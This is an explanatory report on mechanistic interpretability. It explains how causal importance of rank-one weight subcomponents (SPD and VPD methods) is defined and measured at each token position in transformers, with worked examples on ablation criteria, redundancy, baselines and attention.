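# Measuring which parts of a transformer's weights matter at each token position

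## What does it mean to attribute a prediction to part of a model's weights?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most of today's language models. Its weights are large matrices of numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every text the model processes. Attributing a prediction to part of those weights means saying how much that part contributed to one particular output, and whether the model would have made the same prediction without it. This question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. They point out that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, so researchers have to study the trained model to find out.

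Finding the weights that matter to a prediction is awkward because a transformer applies all its weights at every token position. Given the text "The sky is", the same matrices process "The", "sky" and "is". If those matrices store the fact that the sky is blue, that fact should matter at "is" but not at "The". We therefore have to identify where in the text the weights mattered, as well as which ones.

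### From tokens to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token has a token position, numbered t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The model starts by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector has 768 entries in the small four-layer model that *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes.

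Every layer then adds something to the vector at every position, and the running total is called the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives its state after layer i as r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾, where a comes from the layer's attention block and m from its MLP (multilayer perceptron). Activations are the vectors a model computes along the way, as distinct from the weights it uses to compute them. A matrix "reads" from the residual stream when it takes the stream as input, and "writes" to it when its output is added back into the sum.

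Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head uses four matrices. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) explains that the query and key matrices determine how strongly one position attends to another, the value matrix determines what information moves, and the output matrix carries it back into the residual stream. At "is", for example, a head multiplies the current vector by the query matrix and the vectors of all three tokens by the key matrix. The better a position's key matches the query, the larger the share of its value vector the head passes on. Heads in these models can attend only to the current and earlier positions, so nothing at "sky" can depend on "is".

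The MLP instead processes each position independently, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes. In the four-layer model, a first matrix expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, a simple nonlinear function acts on each of these separately, and a second matrix reduces the result to 768. The 3,072 numbers in the middle are called neurons. Each layer has six matrices, so the model has 24, with about 28 million weights in total, and all of them are used at every position.

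After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into next-token probabilities, which add up to one. The model produces a set of these probabilities at each position, so "The sky is" yields three predictions, the last for the token after "is". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full equations.

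To measure the effect of removing part of the model, we compare the token probabilities before and after the removal. The usual measure is the KL divergence, the sum over all tokens of p · log(p/q), where p is the original model's probability and q the altered model's. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as the altered model gives too little probability to tokens that were likely under the original. Suppose the original model gives "blue" 0.8 and "dark" 0.2, and the altered one gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. Ferrando and colleagues also mention a narrower measure, the difference between the logits of two chosen tokens. It can show whether "blue" became less likely relative to "dark", but it would miss a change that moved probability from both in the same proportion to "cloudy".

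### Inputs, activations and weights

"What was responsible for this prediction?" can mean at least three things, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

Attributing a prediction can mean finding which earlier tokens in the input mattered to it. In *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, Oh and Schuler (2023) split the logits at a position into one share per input token plus a remainder that belongs to no token. They subtract one token's share, apply softmax again, and record how far the log probability of the actual next word falls. In a model of about 125 million parameters, this score correlated only weakly with two popular alternatives, the attention weights and the size of the gradient (how fast the output changes when the input changes slightly). They suggest that the gradient differs from their score because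 it shrinks towards zero when the model already gives the correct word a high probability. Their score does not measure what the later layers would have done without a token, because it subtracts the token's share after the model has run.

Another meaning concerns activations. The experimenter runs the model, overwrites one intermediate value, and lets the rest of the computation continue. Ferrando and colleagues describe the common replacements as zero, an average over many texts, or the value from a different text. These experiments always involve token positions, because an activation exists only at a position. Arora and colleagues therefore count the same neuron at two positions as two separate objects.

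The third question is about the weights, and answering the second does not answer it. Suppose an experimenter finds a direction in the residual stream at "is" that stands for "colour of the sky", and shows that erasing it changes the prediction. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) observe in *Weights Read and Write Features* that such a finding does not directly reveal which weights created the information or which ones use it. Goodfire, the company where much of this work now takes place, compares this in its post *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* to studying a program through its runtime variables without opening the source code. Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour by editing its weights needs to know which weights to edit, and Bushnaq and colleagues argue that accounts built on activations make this hard to work out.

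These three kinds of attribution are easily confused because they use similar methods. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han et al., 2025) shows that researchers use perturbations, gradients and linear approximations whatever they are attributing to. The paper divides attribution differently, into input features, training data and model components. Attribution to training data, which identifies the documents a model learned something from, is a separate subject. The paper's "components" include neurons, heads and whole layers, so it groups activations and weights together, but this report needs to separate them.

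### A matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces

To attribute a prediction to part of a model's weights, we first have to divide the weights into parts. A single matrix entry is too small to mean much and a whole matrix is too big, so the methods in this field use something in between, the rank-one matrix. It is defined by two vectors, u and v, and written u vᵀ, with u_i times v_j as the entry in row i and column j. Multiplying it by an activation vector x gives u scaled by the number v·x, so the matrix reads along the direction v and writes along the direction u. The number v·x, usually rescaled by the length of u, is called the subcomponent activation.

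Any weight matrix W equals a sum of such pieces, W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ, and each piece is a subcomponent. Here is a 2×2 case:

```
[ 1   0 ]     [ 1   0 ]     [ 0   0 ]
[ 3  -2 ]  =  [ 1   0 ]  +  [ 2  -2 ]
```

The first piece has u = (1, 1) and v = (1, 0). The second has u = (0, 2) and v = (1, −1). The same matrix also splits column by column, into a piece with u = (1, 3) and v = (1, 0) and a piece with u = (0, −2) and v = (0, 1). Both splits are exact, so they give the same output for every input, but they can differ in how many pieces contribute to that output.

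| Activation vector at the position | Readings v·x, first split | Readings v·x, column split | Output Wx |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 0 and −1 | 0 and 1 | (0, −2) |
| (1, 0) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | (1, 3) |

At a position where the activation vector is (1, 1), the second piece of the first split outputs zero, so ablating (removing) it there would change nothing. At (0, 1), the first piece outputs zero instead. In this sense, a fixed set of weights can matter at one token and not at the next.

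The table also shows why choosing a split is a problem. If the inputs are mostly (1, 1) and (0, 1), the first split gives the shorter account, with one working piece at each position. If they are mostly (1, 0) and (0, 1), the column split does. We can't choose between them from W alone. Cao and colleagues make the more general point that a weight matrix has many decompositions, and we have to look at the matrix in use to know which pieces the model uses.

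Removing a subcomponent at position t subtracts (v·x_t)u from the matrix's output there, so ablating weights at one position is always equivalent to editing an activation. Working with weights adds the constraint that u and v are the same at every position, so a good split of the matrix has to make sense across all positions at once. When v·x_t is zero, removing the subcomponent changes nothing at that position. Removing it may also make no difference when v·x_t is large, because later layers can cancel its contribution or be insensitive to it. Deciding when a subcomponent matters therefore requires a definition of causal importance based on the model's final output.

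Two pieces were enough in the example, as they are for any 2×2 matrix. The smallest number of rank-one pieces that can rebuild a matrix is its rank, which never exceeds the number of rows or columns. Decompositions in this field may use more pieces than that because of superposition. In superposition, a vector represents more features (properties of the input, such as "this is a colour word") than it has dimensions, using directions that partly overlap. This works when few features are present at once, because they then seldom interfere with each other.

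*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this effect in small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when the features were often present together, but could represent more than two when the features were rare. In a network that stores all five, the matrix has two rows and five columns, so its rank is at most two and two pieces can rebuild it. But unless some of the five directions lie on one line, at least three of the features would then need both pieces. Five pieces, one for each column, work better because each reads one feature and writes that feature's direction, so an input with a single feature needs only one piece. Goodfire reports that one of the decomposition methods found this solution. It started with 20 subcomponents, matched one to each of the five directions and shrank the other fifteen to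 almost nothing.

Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, produces no more pieces than the matrix's rank. Bushnaq and colleagues write that their method is similar, except that it allows more pieces than the rank and groups parts of the matrix by their downstream effects.

### Why not neurons or attention heads?

A transformer's neurons are ready-made rank-one parts. Each column of the MLP's second matrix holds what one neuron writes to the residual stream, so the column split above is a split by neuron. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) grant that describing a network neuron by neuron is perfectly accurate. They object that the description is needlessly long and that neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. They suppose that a model might store "The sky is blue" across many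 neurons in several layers, and contend that a single direction in the space of all weights would still implement it. This is a conjecture about how networks are organised, and they concede in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

Attention heads raise a different difficulty. A head in the four-layer model works in 128 dimensions, so it has room for many computations, and one computation can also be spread across several heads. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* cites a case in which a query piece and a key piece, each distributed across heads, together make a position attend to the previous token. An analyst who treats the head as the smallest unit would see fragments of this computation in several heads.

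The case against neurons is weaker than it looked a few years ago. Arora and colleagues tested neurons on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, by measuring how strongly it prefers "are" to "is" after phrases like "The parents". About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of that preference when every other neuron was set to its average value, and ablating those 200 nearly eliminated it. This matched the results for features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to re-express activations in more interpretable units. Neurons had done worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons measured the MLP's output vector instead of the neurons themselves, which made the circuits about a hundred times larger.

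That result weakens the claim that explanations in terms of neurons must be long, though it covers only four sentence templates. Each neuron in a short list may also still do several jobs. Whether neurons do so is disputed. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites a proposal by Cammarata that much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons generalising across related patterns. If so, a neuron with a puzzling list of triggers is poor evidence for superposition, which Barez and colleagues still class as a hypothesis. Using rank-one subcomponents doesn't require settling this dispute, because they can line up with single neurons where neurons are the right units and differ from them elsewhere.

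Braun and colleagues published the first method for finding such parts automatically, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced the method of the same name (SPD) in June, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended it to small transformers in November. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the method used to decompose 24 of the four-layer model's matrices, dates from April 2026.

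## When does a component count as causally important?

SPD and VPD both define a component's causal importance for a given input by how much of the component we can remove without changing the model's output. If we can remove all of it, the component is causally unimportant for that input. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues define importance for a static model, which maps one input vector to one output, so each component has one importance value per input. In a transformer, the values also differ between token positions.

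### Importance as a limit on removal

Suppose we have already split the weights into components. Each one gets a causal importance g between 0 and 1. To test these values, we multiply every component by a mask m and run the model again:

m = g + (1 − g)r, where r can be any number from 0 to 1.

The importance g sets the mask's minimum value. If g is 1, the mask is 1 whatever r is, and the component stays intact. If g is 0, the mask equals r, so we may remove the component completely, partly or not at all. If g is 0.4, the mask can be anywhere between 0.4 and 1.

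Every component has its own r. The masked matrix is W′ = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ, and the importance values are valid only if f(x | W′) ≈ f(x | W) for every choice of the r's. Setting every r to 1 gives back the original model, while setting every r to 0 scales each component down as far as its importance allows.

Giving every component an importance of 1 would pass this test, because we would never remove anything, so the values must also be as small as possible while still passing. Bushnaq and colleagues consider it intractable to measure these values directly, so they train an auxiliary network, the importance predictor, to estimate them and penalise it for large values. Trying every r is also infeasible, so SPD samples masks at random, and VPD also searches for damaging ones.

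An importance between 0 and 1 is the smallest factor we can scale a component by without changing the output, not the share of the output that the component produces. Suppose a component contributes 2 to an output that cannot exceed 1, so that scaling the component by m gives an output of min(1, 2m). The output stays at 1 until m drops below 0.5, so the component's importance is 0.5. Removing the component completely would still take the output from 1 to 0.

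### Removing components together or in any combination

A set of components can count as unimportant under a weak or a strict criterion. The weak criterion is that removing all of them together preserves the output. The strict criterion is that removing any combination of them, wholly or partly, preserves it. With ten components, the weak criterion covers one altered model, while the strict criterion covers 1,024 all-or-nothing combinations and all the partial removals in between.

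The two criteria disagree when components cancel. Suppose A contributes +3, B contributes −3 and C contributes +2, so the output is 2.

| What we remove | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| A and B | 2 |
| A only | −1 |
| B only | 5 |
| Half of A | 0.5 |

Under the weak criterion, we can call A and B unimportant and keep only C. Under the strict criterion, all three components have an importance of 1. If we allow partial removal, we can also satisfy the weak criterion by scaling A down to two thirds and removing both B and C, because the output is still 2. We would then name A as the only important component, although B cancels A's entire effect in the real model.

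In the VPD report, Bushnaq and colleagues choose the strict criterion because a decomposition can pass the weak one and have nothing to do with how the model works. Suppose a model has a single weight that multiplies its input by 5, and we split that weight into P = 5, Q = 5 and R = −5. We declare P important for the input 1, Q important for the input 2, and R never important. The split adds up to the original weight and passes the weak criterion on both inputs, because the one component we keep always multiplies by 5. But we have made up two specialised components where the model has one general one. The split fails the strict criterion because if we remove only R on the input 1, P and Q together give 10 instead of 5.

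Bushnaq and colleagues describe the same trick applied to the whole training set. One could invent a separate component for every training input, chosen only to reproduce the model's output on that input, and add a leftover component so that they all sum to the model's weights. The components would then be a lookup table of the training data. The researchers want to exclude such tables so that they can combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole model. If the strict criterion holds, we can keep the components that matter for one input together with those that matter for another, and the model will still give the right output on both.

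The criterion has drawbacks, however. If 50 components each add 0.01 to the output and another 50 each subtract 0.01, removing all 100 changes nothing, but removing only the positive ones lowers the output by 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues expect something like this in models with superposition, where idle circuits each add a little noise. They would like to call those circuits unimportant, but concede that they could not do so under a fully strict test.

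The answer also depends on how we divided the weights. If we treat A and B from the table as one component, it contributes zero, so we can remove it. VPD tests rank-one subcomponents separately and groups them only afterwards, so it can count two cancelling subcomponents as important even if they belong to a single mechanism that contributes nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their test stricter than necessary, and say it is unclear whether it causes substantial problems in practice.

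### When either of two components would do

Redundancy causes a different problem that the strict criterion does not solve. If the output is min(1, a + b) and a = b = 1, dropping either component alone leaves the output at 1, but dropping both reduces it to 0.

With masks, the output is min(1, m_a + m_b). It is lowest when both masks are at their floors, so the condition holds whenever g_a + g_b is at least 1. We can meet it by setting the importances to g_a = 1 and g_b = 0, or the other way round, and neither choice is better.

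Values of 0.5 and 0.5 would also satisfy the condition, with the same total. Which solution training tends towards depends on the penalty, which sums g^p over all components. With p = 2, the penalty is 0.5 for the even split and 1 for naming a single component. With p = 0.4, it is about 1.52 for the even split and still 1 for the single component. VPD lowers p from 2 to 0.4 during training, so by the end the penalty is lower for naming one component and dropping the other. The definition doesn't determine which one is named, and the choice may depend on chance during training.

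If a has an importance of 1 and b has 0, removing a alone doesn't change the output, because b is still there. Bushnaq and colleagues' explanation of an importance of 1, that one should not be able to ablate the component without affecting the output, is therefore false in this case. The value guarantees only that we cannot remove a and still be free to remove b.

The important components are one set that is enough to produce the output, but there may be others, so it would be wrong to call them "the" cause. Deleting an important component may therefore not suppress the behaviour it contributes to. An importance of 0 shows only that the model can produce the output without that component as long as the important ones remain. The model may still use the component when it is present.

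It is hard to tell how often this happens in real language models. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used two methods to estimate which attention heads and MLP blocks five models rely on for six tasks. For the same model and task, the two methods' selections had an overlap of only 0.23 (the number of shared parts divided by the number of distinct parts selected by either method). One method's selections for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. Redundancy could explain the disagreement between methods, since each might pick a different sufficient set. But estimation error could also explain it, because both methods estimate the effects of interventions without carrying each one out.

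### Are ablations really causal?

Christensen and Smith use the same definition of importance but caution that ablations are "not truly causal" because they are subject to interactions within the model. They cite *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), which analyses 26 methods that explain a model's behaviour by removing parts of its input.

The argument in that paper is narrower than the objection. Covert and colleagues show that removing one input feature at a time ignores interactions, so correlated features can all score near zero even if they matter a great deal together. Similarly, a and b above each score zero when we remove them one at a time. Covert and colleagues don't deny that removal is a causal method, and they trace it to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares what happens with and without a given factor. Li and Subramani also treat ablation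 as a causal intervention. They write it in the standard notation as do(S ← 0), which means setting the activations of the components S to zero.

Ablating a component measures the effect of removing it, but that effect depends on which other components are present, so it shouldn't be read as the component's own contribution. The strict criterion partly addresses this by requiring that the output be preserved under every combination of removals, but it doesn't show how to divide credit among components that work together.

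Covert and colleagues favour the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that divides credit among the components. To compute it, we add the components one by one to an empty model, record how much each addition changes the output, and average each component's changes over all orders. In the redundant case, whichever component is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5.

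By contrast, both components are necessary when the output is a × b, again with a = b = 1. Something similar happens in an attention head, where query and key vectors multiply each other.

| Case | Drop in output when removed alone | Causal importance (strict) | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation: A, B, C | 3, −3, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 3, −3, 2 |
| Either is enough: a, b | 0, 0 | 1, 0 or 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
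| Both are necessary: a, b | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The Shapley value always gives a single answer, and the components' shares add up to the difference between the full model's output and its output with every component removed. But two components get the same scores whether either one is enough or both are necessary. Causal importance distinguishes these cases, but when either component is enough, the choice between them is arbitrary. Finding a short list of components that reproduces the output requires causal importance, while dividing credit for the output among components requires something like the Shapley value.

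Computing Shapley values exactly also requires running the model for every subset of components. Twenty components would take more than a million runs, so researchers use approximations. Christensen and Smith leave a better definition of importance for interacting features to future work.

### What replaces a removed component?

When we remove a component from a model, we have to put some value, called the baseline, in its place. A mask of 0 sets the component's contribution to zero. Experiments on activations often use an average or the value from another input, and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses a constant found by optimisation. The choice of baseline can change which components look important.

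Zero is not always a neutral value. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) points out that it can be highly unusual at a given place in the network, and can then act as a strong signal. Suppose a component contributes between 4.9 and 5.1 on every input. The later layers have only received contributions of about 5, so setting the contribution to zero may disrupt them and make the component look important everywhere. Replacing it with its average of 5 changes it by at most 0.1. This fits the experiments in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), where zero ablation required keeping more components to maintain good performance.

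Replacing a component's contribution with its average can also cause problems. If a component contributes +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, its average is 0, a value it never takes. For input features, Covert and colleagues justify substituting the average by assuming that the features are independent and the model is linear, but they note that these assumptions rarely hold.

The choice of baseline does not always affect the conclusions. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they repeated their zero-ablation experiments with averages. They also compared each ablation with the removal of a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. This control is useful with any baseline, because removing any parts of a network can do some damage.

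Bushnaq and colleagues argue in the VPD report that they don't need to choose a baseline for activations because they work on the weights. They are right that every setting of the masks gives a set of weights that the original architecture could have. But removing a subcomponent still sets its contribution to the matrix's output to zero, so their method still relies on a baseline of zero.

Replacing a component's contribution with zero is a defensible way to test whether its weights matter. If the component contributes a steady 5 and the model fails without that contribution, the weights that produce it matter. Replacing the contribution with its average instead tests whether its specific value on this input matters. A component can therefore be important on every input by the zero test while carrying almost no information that distinguishes one input from another.

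The baseline also affects how well a method appears to perform. Covert and colleagues ranked the pixels of handwritten digits by importance, removed the top-ranked ones first, and measured how much the model's loss rose, with a larger rise indicating a better ranking. They produced one ranking by setting pixels to zero and another by using a second model trained to cope with missing pixels. When the test also set pixels to zero, the zero-based ranking scored 10.3 and the other scored 4.4. When the test used the second model, the zero-based ranking scored 0.5 and the other scored 3.2. A decomposition that researchers both train and test by scaling weights towards zero could benefit in the same way.

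If we remove every query and key subcomponent of an attention head, no position matches better than any other, so all of them get equal attention. Christensen and Smith point out that the head is still in use, because it passes on an average of the value vectors. An importance of 0 for all of the query and key subcomponents therefore means only that uniform attention is good enough for this input. For this reason, they don't compare the size of their decomposition with the results of pruning methods, which delete parts of a network to make it smaller.

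### Degrees of importance

The SPD paper presents importance as a matter of degree. In the VPD report, however, Bushnaq and colleagues write that their importance predictor mostly sorts subcomponents into two groups, those that matter and those that don't.

A simple calculation suggests one reason. Suppose a component adds c to the output and we tolerate a change of up to 0.1. Multiplying the component by g changes the output by c(1 − g), so its importance, the smallest g we can use, is 1 − 0.1/c, or 0 if c is below 0.1. A contribution of 0.2 gets an importance of 0.5, a contribution of 1 gets 0.9, and a contribution of 10 gets 0.99. Contributions well above the tolerance all get values close to 1, so importance hardly distinguishes a contribution of 1 from a contribution of 10. In SPD and VPD, the tolerance results from the balance in training between reproducing the output accurately and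 keeping importance values small, rather than being set by hand.

Bushnaq and colleagues propose training the predictor to output a cut-off scale instead. The cut-off is how much accuracy we must be willing to give up before we can leave a subcomponent out. In the example, the cut-offs would be 1 and 10, which would make the difference between the two components clear. A user could then use the same decomposition to get either a short, rough account of a prediction or a longer, more accurate one.

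The present importance values already allow this to some extent. In the four-layer language model, keeping every subcomponent with an importance above 0 gives a loss (the average −log p of the actual next token) of 2.94. Keeping only those above 0.5 gives 3.02, compared with 2.71 for the original model. But Bushnaq and colleagues did not train the predictor for this use, and the cut-off scale remains a suggestion for future work. The scale also would not remove the problem of redundancy. When either of two components would do, we can drop one without harm, but dropping the other as well removes everything they contributed, so their places on the scale depend on which we drop first.

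## What changes when the model reads a sequence of tokens?

When a model reads a sequence of tokens, a subcomponent's causal importance needs a position index. We write it as g(t, c), with a separate value for subcomponent c at each token position t. The mask becomes

m(t, c) = g(t, c) + (1 − g(t, c)) r(t, c),

and because every position has its own r, the ablated run uses a different matrix at each position:

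W′_t = Σ_c m(t, c) u_c v_cᵀ.

Only the masks depend on the token position t. Suppose a matrix has two subcomponents and the text has three tokens. If the first subcomponent matters only at token 3 and the second only at token 1, the most heavily ablated run uses only the second subcomponent at token 1, neither at token 2, and only the first at token 3.

The number of masks grows with the length of the text. Bushnaq and colleagues split the four-layer model into 38,912 subcomponents, and the model reads up to 512 tokens at a time. One ablated run on a full-length text therefore needs 512 × 38,912 masks, or about 20 million.

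Computing a single importance per text would take much less compute, but it would hide most of what we want to know. For example, the key subcomponent 1.attn.k:119 responds mainly to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and is causally important on 16% of tokens. (The name gives the layer, counted from 0, then the matrix and the subcomponent's number.) With one importance per text, we would have to call it important throughout any text that contains a comma. The position index makes little difference for other subcomponents, such as 1.attn.q:316, a query subcomponent in the same layer that is important on 96.7% of tokens. Three key subcomponents tend to be important only on the first few tokens of a text, so their importance depends on the position itself.

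Masking each position separately makes the strict criterion stricter. Suppose a subcomponent adds 3 to a later output through one position and subtracts 3 through another. Deleting it from the weights removes both contributions, so the output stays the same. Masking by position also tests removing it at one position and keeping it at the other, which changes the output by 3. The subcomponent counts as important at both positions, even though we could delete it from the model without changing the output on this text.

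Position-specific masks also weaken the argument that every setting of the masks gives weights the original architecture could have. The argument still holds at each position separately, but an ordinary transformer uses the same weights at every position, so the original architecture could not perform the ablated run as a whole.

### Where an attention head's weights do their work

An attention head applies its matrices at different positions, even within the same step. If the head moves information from "sky" to "is", it applies the query and output matrices at "is" and the key and value matrices at "sky". The importance values for a single computation are therefore spread across token positions.

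Christensen and Smith show this in a toy transformer with two layers, one head per layer and no MLPs. Each input is a string of random tokens with a special token, s, at one random position and again at the end. The model has to predict m, the token that followed the first s. It can do this in two steps. In the first layer, m attends to the s before it and records that it follows an s. In the second layer, the final s attends to m and copies its identity.

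After decomposing the model, they counted how many subcomponents of each matrix were active (had an importance above zero) at each position, on average:

| Matrix | First s | m | Final s | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 query | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Layer 1 key | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.183 |
| Layer 1 value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 2 query | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 2 key | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
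| Layer 2 value | 0 | 5.053 | 0 | 0 |

The active subcomponents are almost exactly where the two-step account predicts. The only exception is the first layer's key matrix, which shows some activity at tokens that play no part in the task. The second layer's value matrix needs about five subcomponents at m. Christensen and Smith suggest that this is because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens, which a single direction cannot do reliably.

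### The same word twice

In a static model, an importance predictor can estimate which subcomponents matter from the vector entering a matrix. The original SPD predictors work this way, each taking as input either that vector or only the subcomponent's response to it. Christensen and Smith point out that this fails on sequences, using the text "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". If we want to preserve the model's prediction after "manager", the second "bank" probably matters more than the first, but a predictor that receives the same vector at both has to give them the same importance.

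In their example, suppose for illustration that "manager" attends to the second "bank" with weight 0.95 and to the first with weight 0.05, and that a value subcomponent adds 2 units to the output per unit of attention.

| Where we remove the subcomponent | Loss in the output at "manager" |
|---|---|
| First "bank" only | 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 |
| Second "bank" only | 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 |
| Both | 2.0 |

If we tolerate a change of 0.1, the smallest importance values that work are 0 at the first "bank" and 1 at the second. A rule that uses only the local vector assigns the same value to both. If that value is 0, the output can fall by 2.0. Staying within the tolerance requires a value of at least 0.95, which protects the subcomponent at the first "bank", where we could have removed it.

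How often two vectors are identical depends on the model. Some transformers add a position signal to each token's vector at the start, so two copies of a word differ slightly. Christensen and Smith acknowledge that their argument may not apply to queries and keys in such models. The four-layer model uses rotary encoding, which adds position information only after the vectors are multiplied by the query and key matrices. Two copies of "bank" therefore enter its first attention layer as the same vector.

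In later layers, attention has already mixed in earlier words, so the vectors for two copies of a word differ, which can help tell the copies apart. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a subcomponent of the first MLP matrix in layer 2 that responds mostly to verbs. In "I'd like to do something like this", its activation is above 12 at "do" and at the first "like", where its importance is 1. At the second "like", which is not a verb, its activation is 2.9 and its importance is 0.

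But context collected this way comes only from earlier tokens. The vector at the second "bank" would be the same if the next word were "closed" instead of "manager". Later tokens could attend to that "bank" quite differently, though, so the importance of its value subcomponents could also be quite different.

### Importance can depend on tokens that come later

Because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, a subcomponent at position t can affect predictions only at t and later positions. In the last layer, the query, output and MLP matrices at t affect only the prediction at t, because no later attention layer can carry their effects to other positions. Keys and values in that layer, and everything in earlier layers, can also affect later predictions, so we have to know what comes after t to decide whether they matter at t.

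The best-documented example is 1.attn.q:308, a query subcomponent in the four-layer model. It activates strongly on most copula verbs (verbs such as "is", "seems" and "looks" that link a subject to a description). But it tends to be important on these verbs in phrases like "There is a theorem" and unimportant in phrases like "the challenge is enormous". Bushnaq and colleagues compared example texts and found that an earlier "it", "there" or "here" usually makes the difference. After "she", "he" or "they", the subcomponent usually has no importance, though they mention exceptions and do not give a rate.

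The way attention works explains the pattern. The score that decides how strongly position t attends to position t′ is a sum over pairs of one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent. Each pair contributes a product:

(query reading at t) × (fit between the two subcomponents) × (key reading at t′).

The readings are the values of v·x at the two positions. The fit depends on the two u vectors and, with rotary encoding, on the distance between t and t′. If either reading is zero, the pair contributes nothing.

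Suppose the query reading at "is" is 4, the key reading at "there" is 5 and the fit is 0.1. The pair then adds 4 × 5 × 0.1 = 2 to the score for "there". If the head can attend only to "there" and one other token, and their scores are otherwise equal, this raises the share of attention on "there" from 50% to 88%. Removing the query subcomponent would return the share to 50%. In "the challenge is enormous", the query reading at "is" may still be 4, but if no earlier token has a reading on a matching key subcomponent, the product is 0 and removing the query subcomponent changes nothing.

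Bushnaq and colleagues found two key subcomponents that fit 1.attn.q:308 well. One, 1.attn.k:218, responds to "it". The other, 1.attn.k:485, responds most strongly to "there" and also to "here" and "it". The match doesn't have to make grammatical sense, and in some of their examples a copula verb late in the text attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

A key component's importance can depend on later tokens. For example, 1.attn.k:485 tends to be important at "there" when a copula verb follows. The model computes the vector at "there" without using later words, so the next word can change the component's importance but not its activation. The evidence for 1.attn.k:218 is less clear, since it is important on any "it", whatever follows, though more so on the "it" in "It is unusual", which refers to nothing. This component may also interact with other query components that don't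 need a copula verb.

These importance values are estimates from the predictor, which, unlike the model, reads the text in both directions, so later tokens can influence them. The product formula independently supports the pattern because it shows that neither half of a pair can affect attention without the other.

Subcomponent activation is still useful because it is local and easy to compute, but it can't replace importance. A list of the strongest activations at "is" in "the challenge is enormous" would include a subcomponent that we could remove there without changing the prediction.

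### Which predictions have to stay the same?

A transformer makes a prediction at every position, so we have to decide which predictions the ablated model must reproduce. VPD normally requires all of them. To study one prediction, such as "her" after "The princess lost", Bushnaq and colleagues keep the subcomponents fixed and look for new importance values that preserve only that prediction.

The choice of which predictions to preserve can change the importances a great deal. In "The princess lost her crown", nothing at "her" or "crown" can affect the prediction made at "lost". If we preserve only that prediction, every subcomponent at those later positions gets an importance of 0. We can also drop the subcomponents at "The" and "princess" that matter only for the predictions made there.

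The "bank" example depends on the same choice. Suppose the comma after "river bank" attends to the first "bank" with weight 0.8. Removing the value subcomponent at the first "bank" then changes the output at the comma by 1.6. If we must also preserve that output to within 0.1, the importance at the first "bank" rises from 0 to about 0.94, while the second "bank" needs about 0.95. A rule that gives both the same importance is now almost right. The case against local predictors is therefore strongest when only one prediction counts. This was true in Christensen and Smith's toy experiment, where they trained and decomposed the model using only the loss on the final token. Even when all predictions count, a local rule fails if later tokens attend to one copy of a word and ignore the other.

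Importance values that preserve every prediction also preserve each one separately, but they are usually larger than any single prediction requires. Adding a token to a text leaves the earlier predictions unchanged and adds a new one to preserve. Importance values that work for the longer text therefore also work for the shorter one, but values that work for the shorter text may not work for the longer one. For example, a key subcomponent at "there" may be removable when the text ends at that word, but become important once "is" follows.

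When we preserve all predictions, we also have to decide how to weigh a small change in many of them against a large change in one. Under a loss that adds up the damage over positions, a change of 0.01 in each of 400 predictions counts as worse than a change of 1 in a single prediction. This could favour subcomponents near the start of a text, because more predictions come after them. A subcomponent that qualifies because of many small changes would be of little use to someone who wants to know why the model produced one particular word.

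Whether a subcomponent is unimportant at position t depends on which predictions we consider. It can be unimportant at "princess" for predicting "her" but essential there for predicting "lost".

### The same problem in circuit discovery

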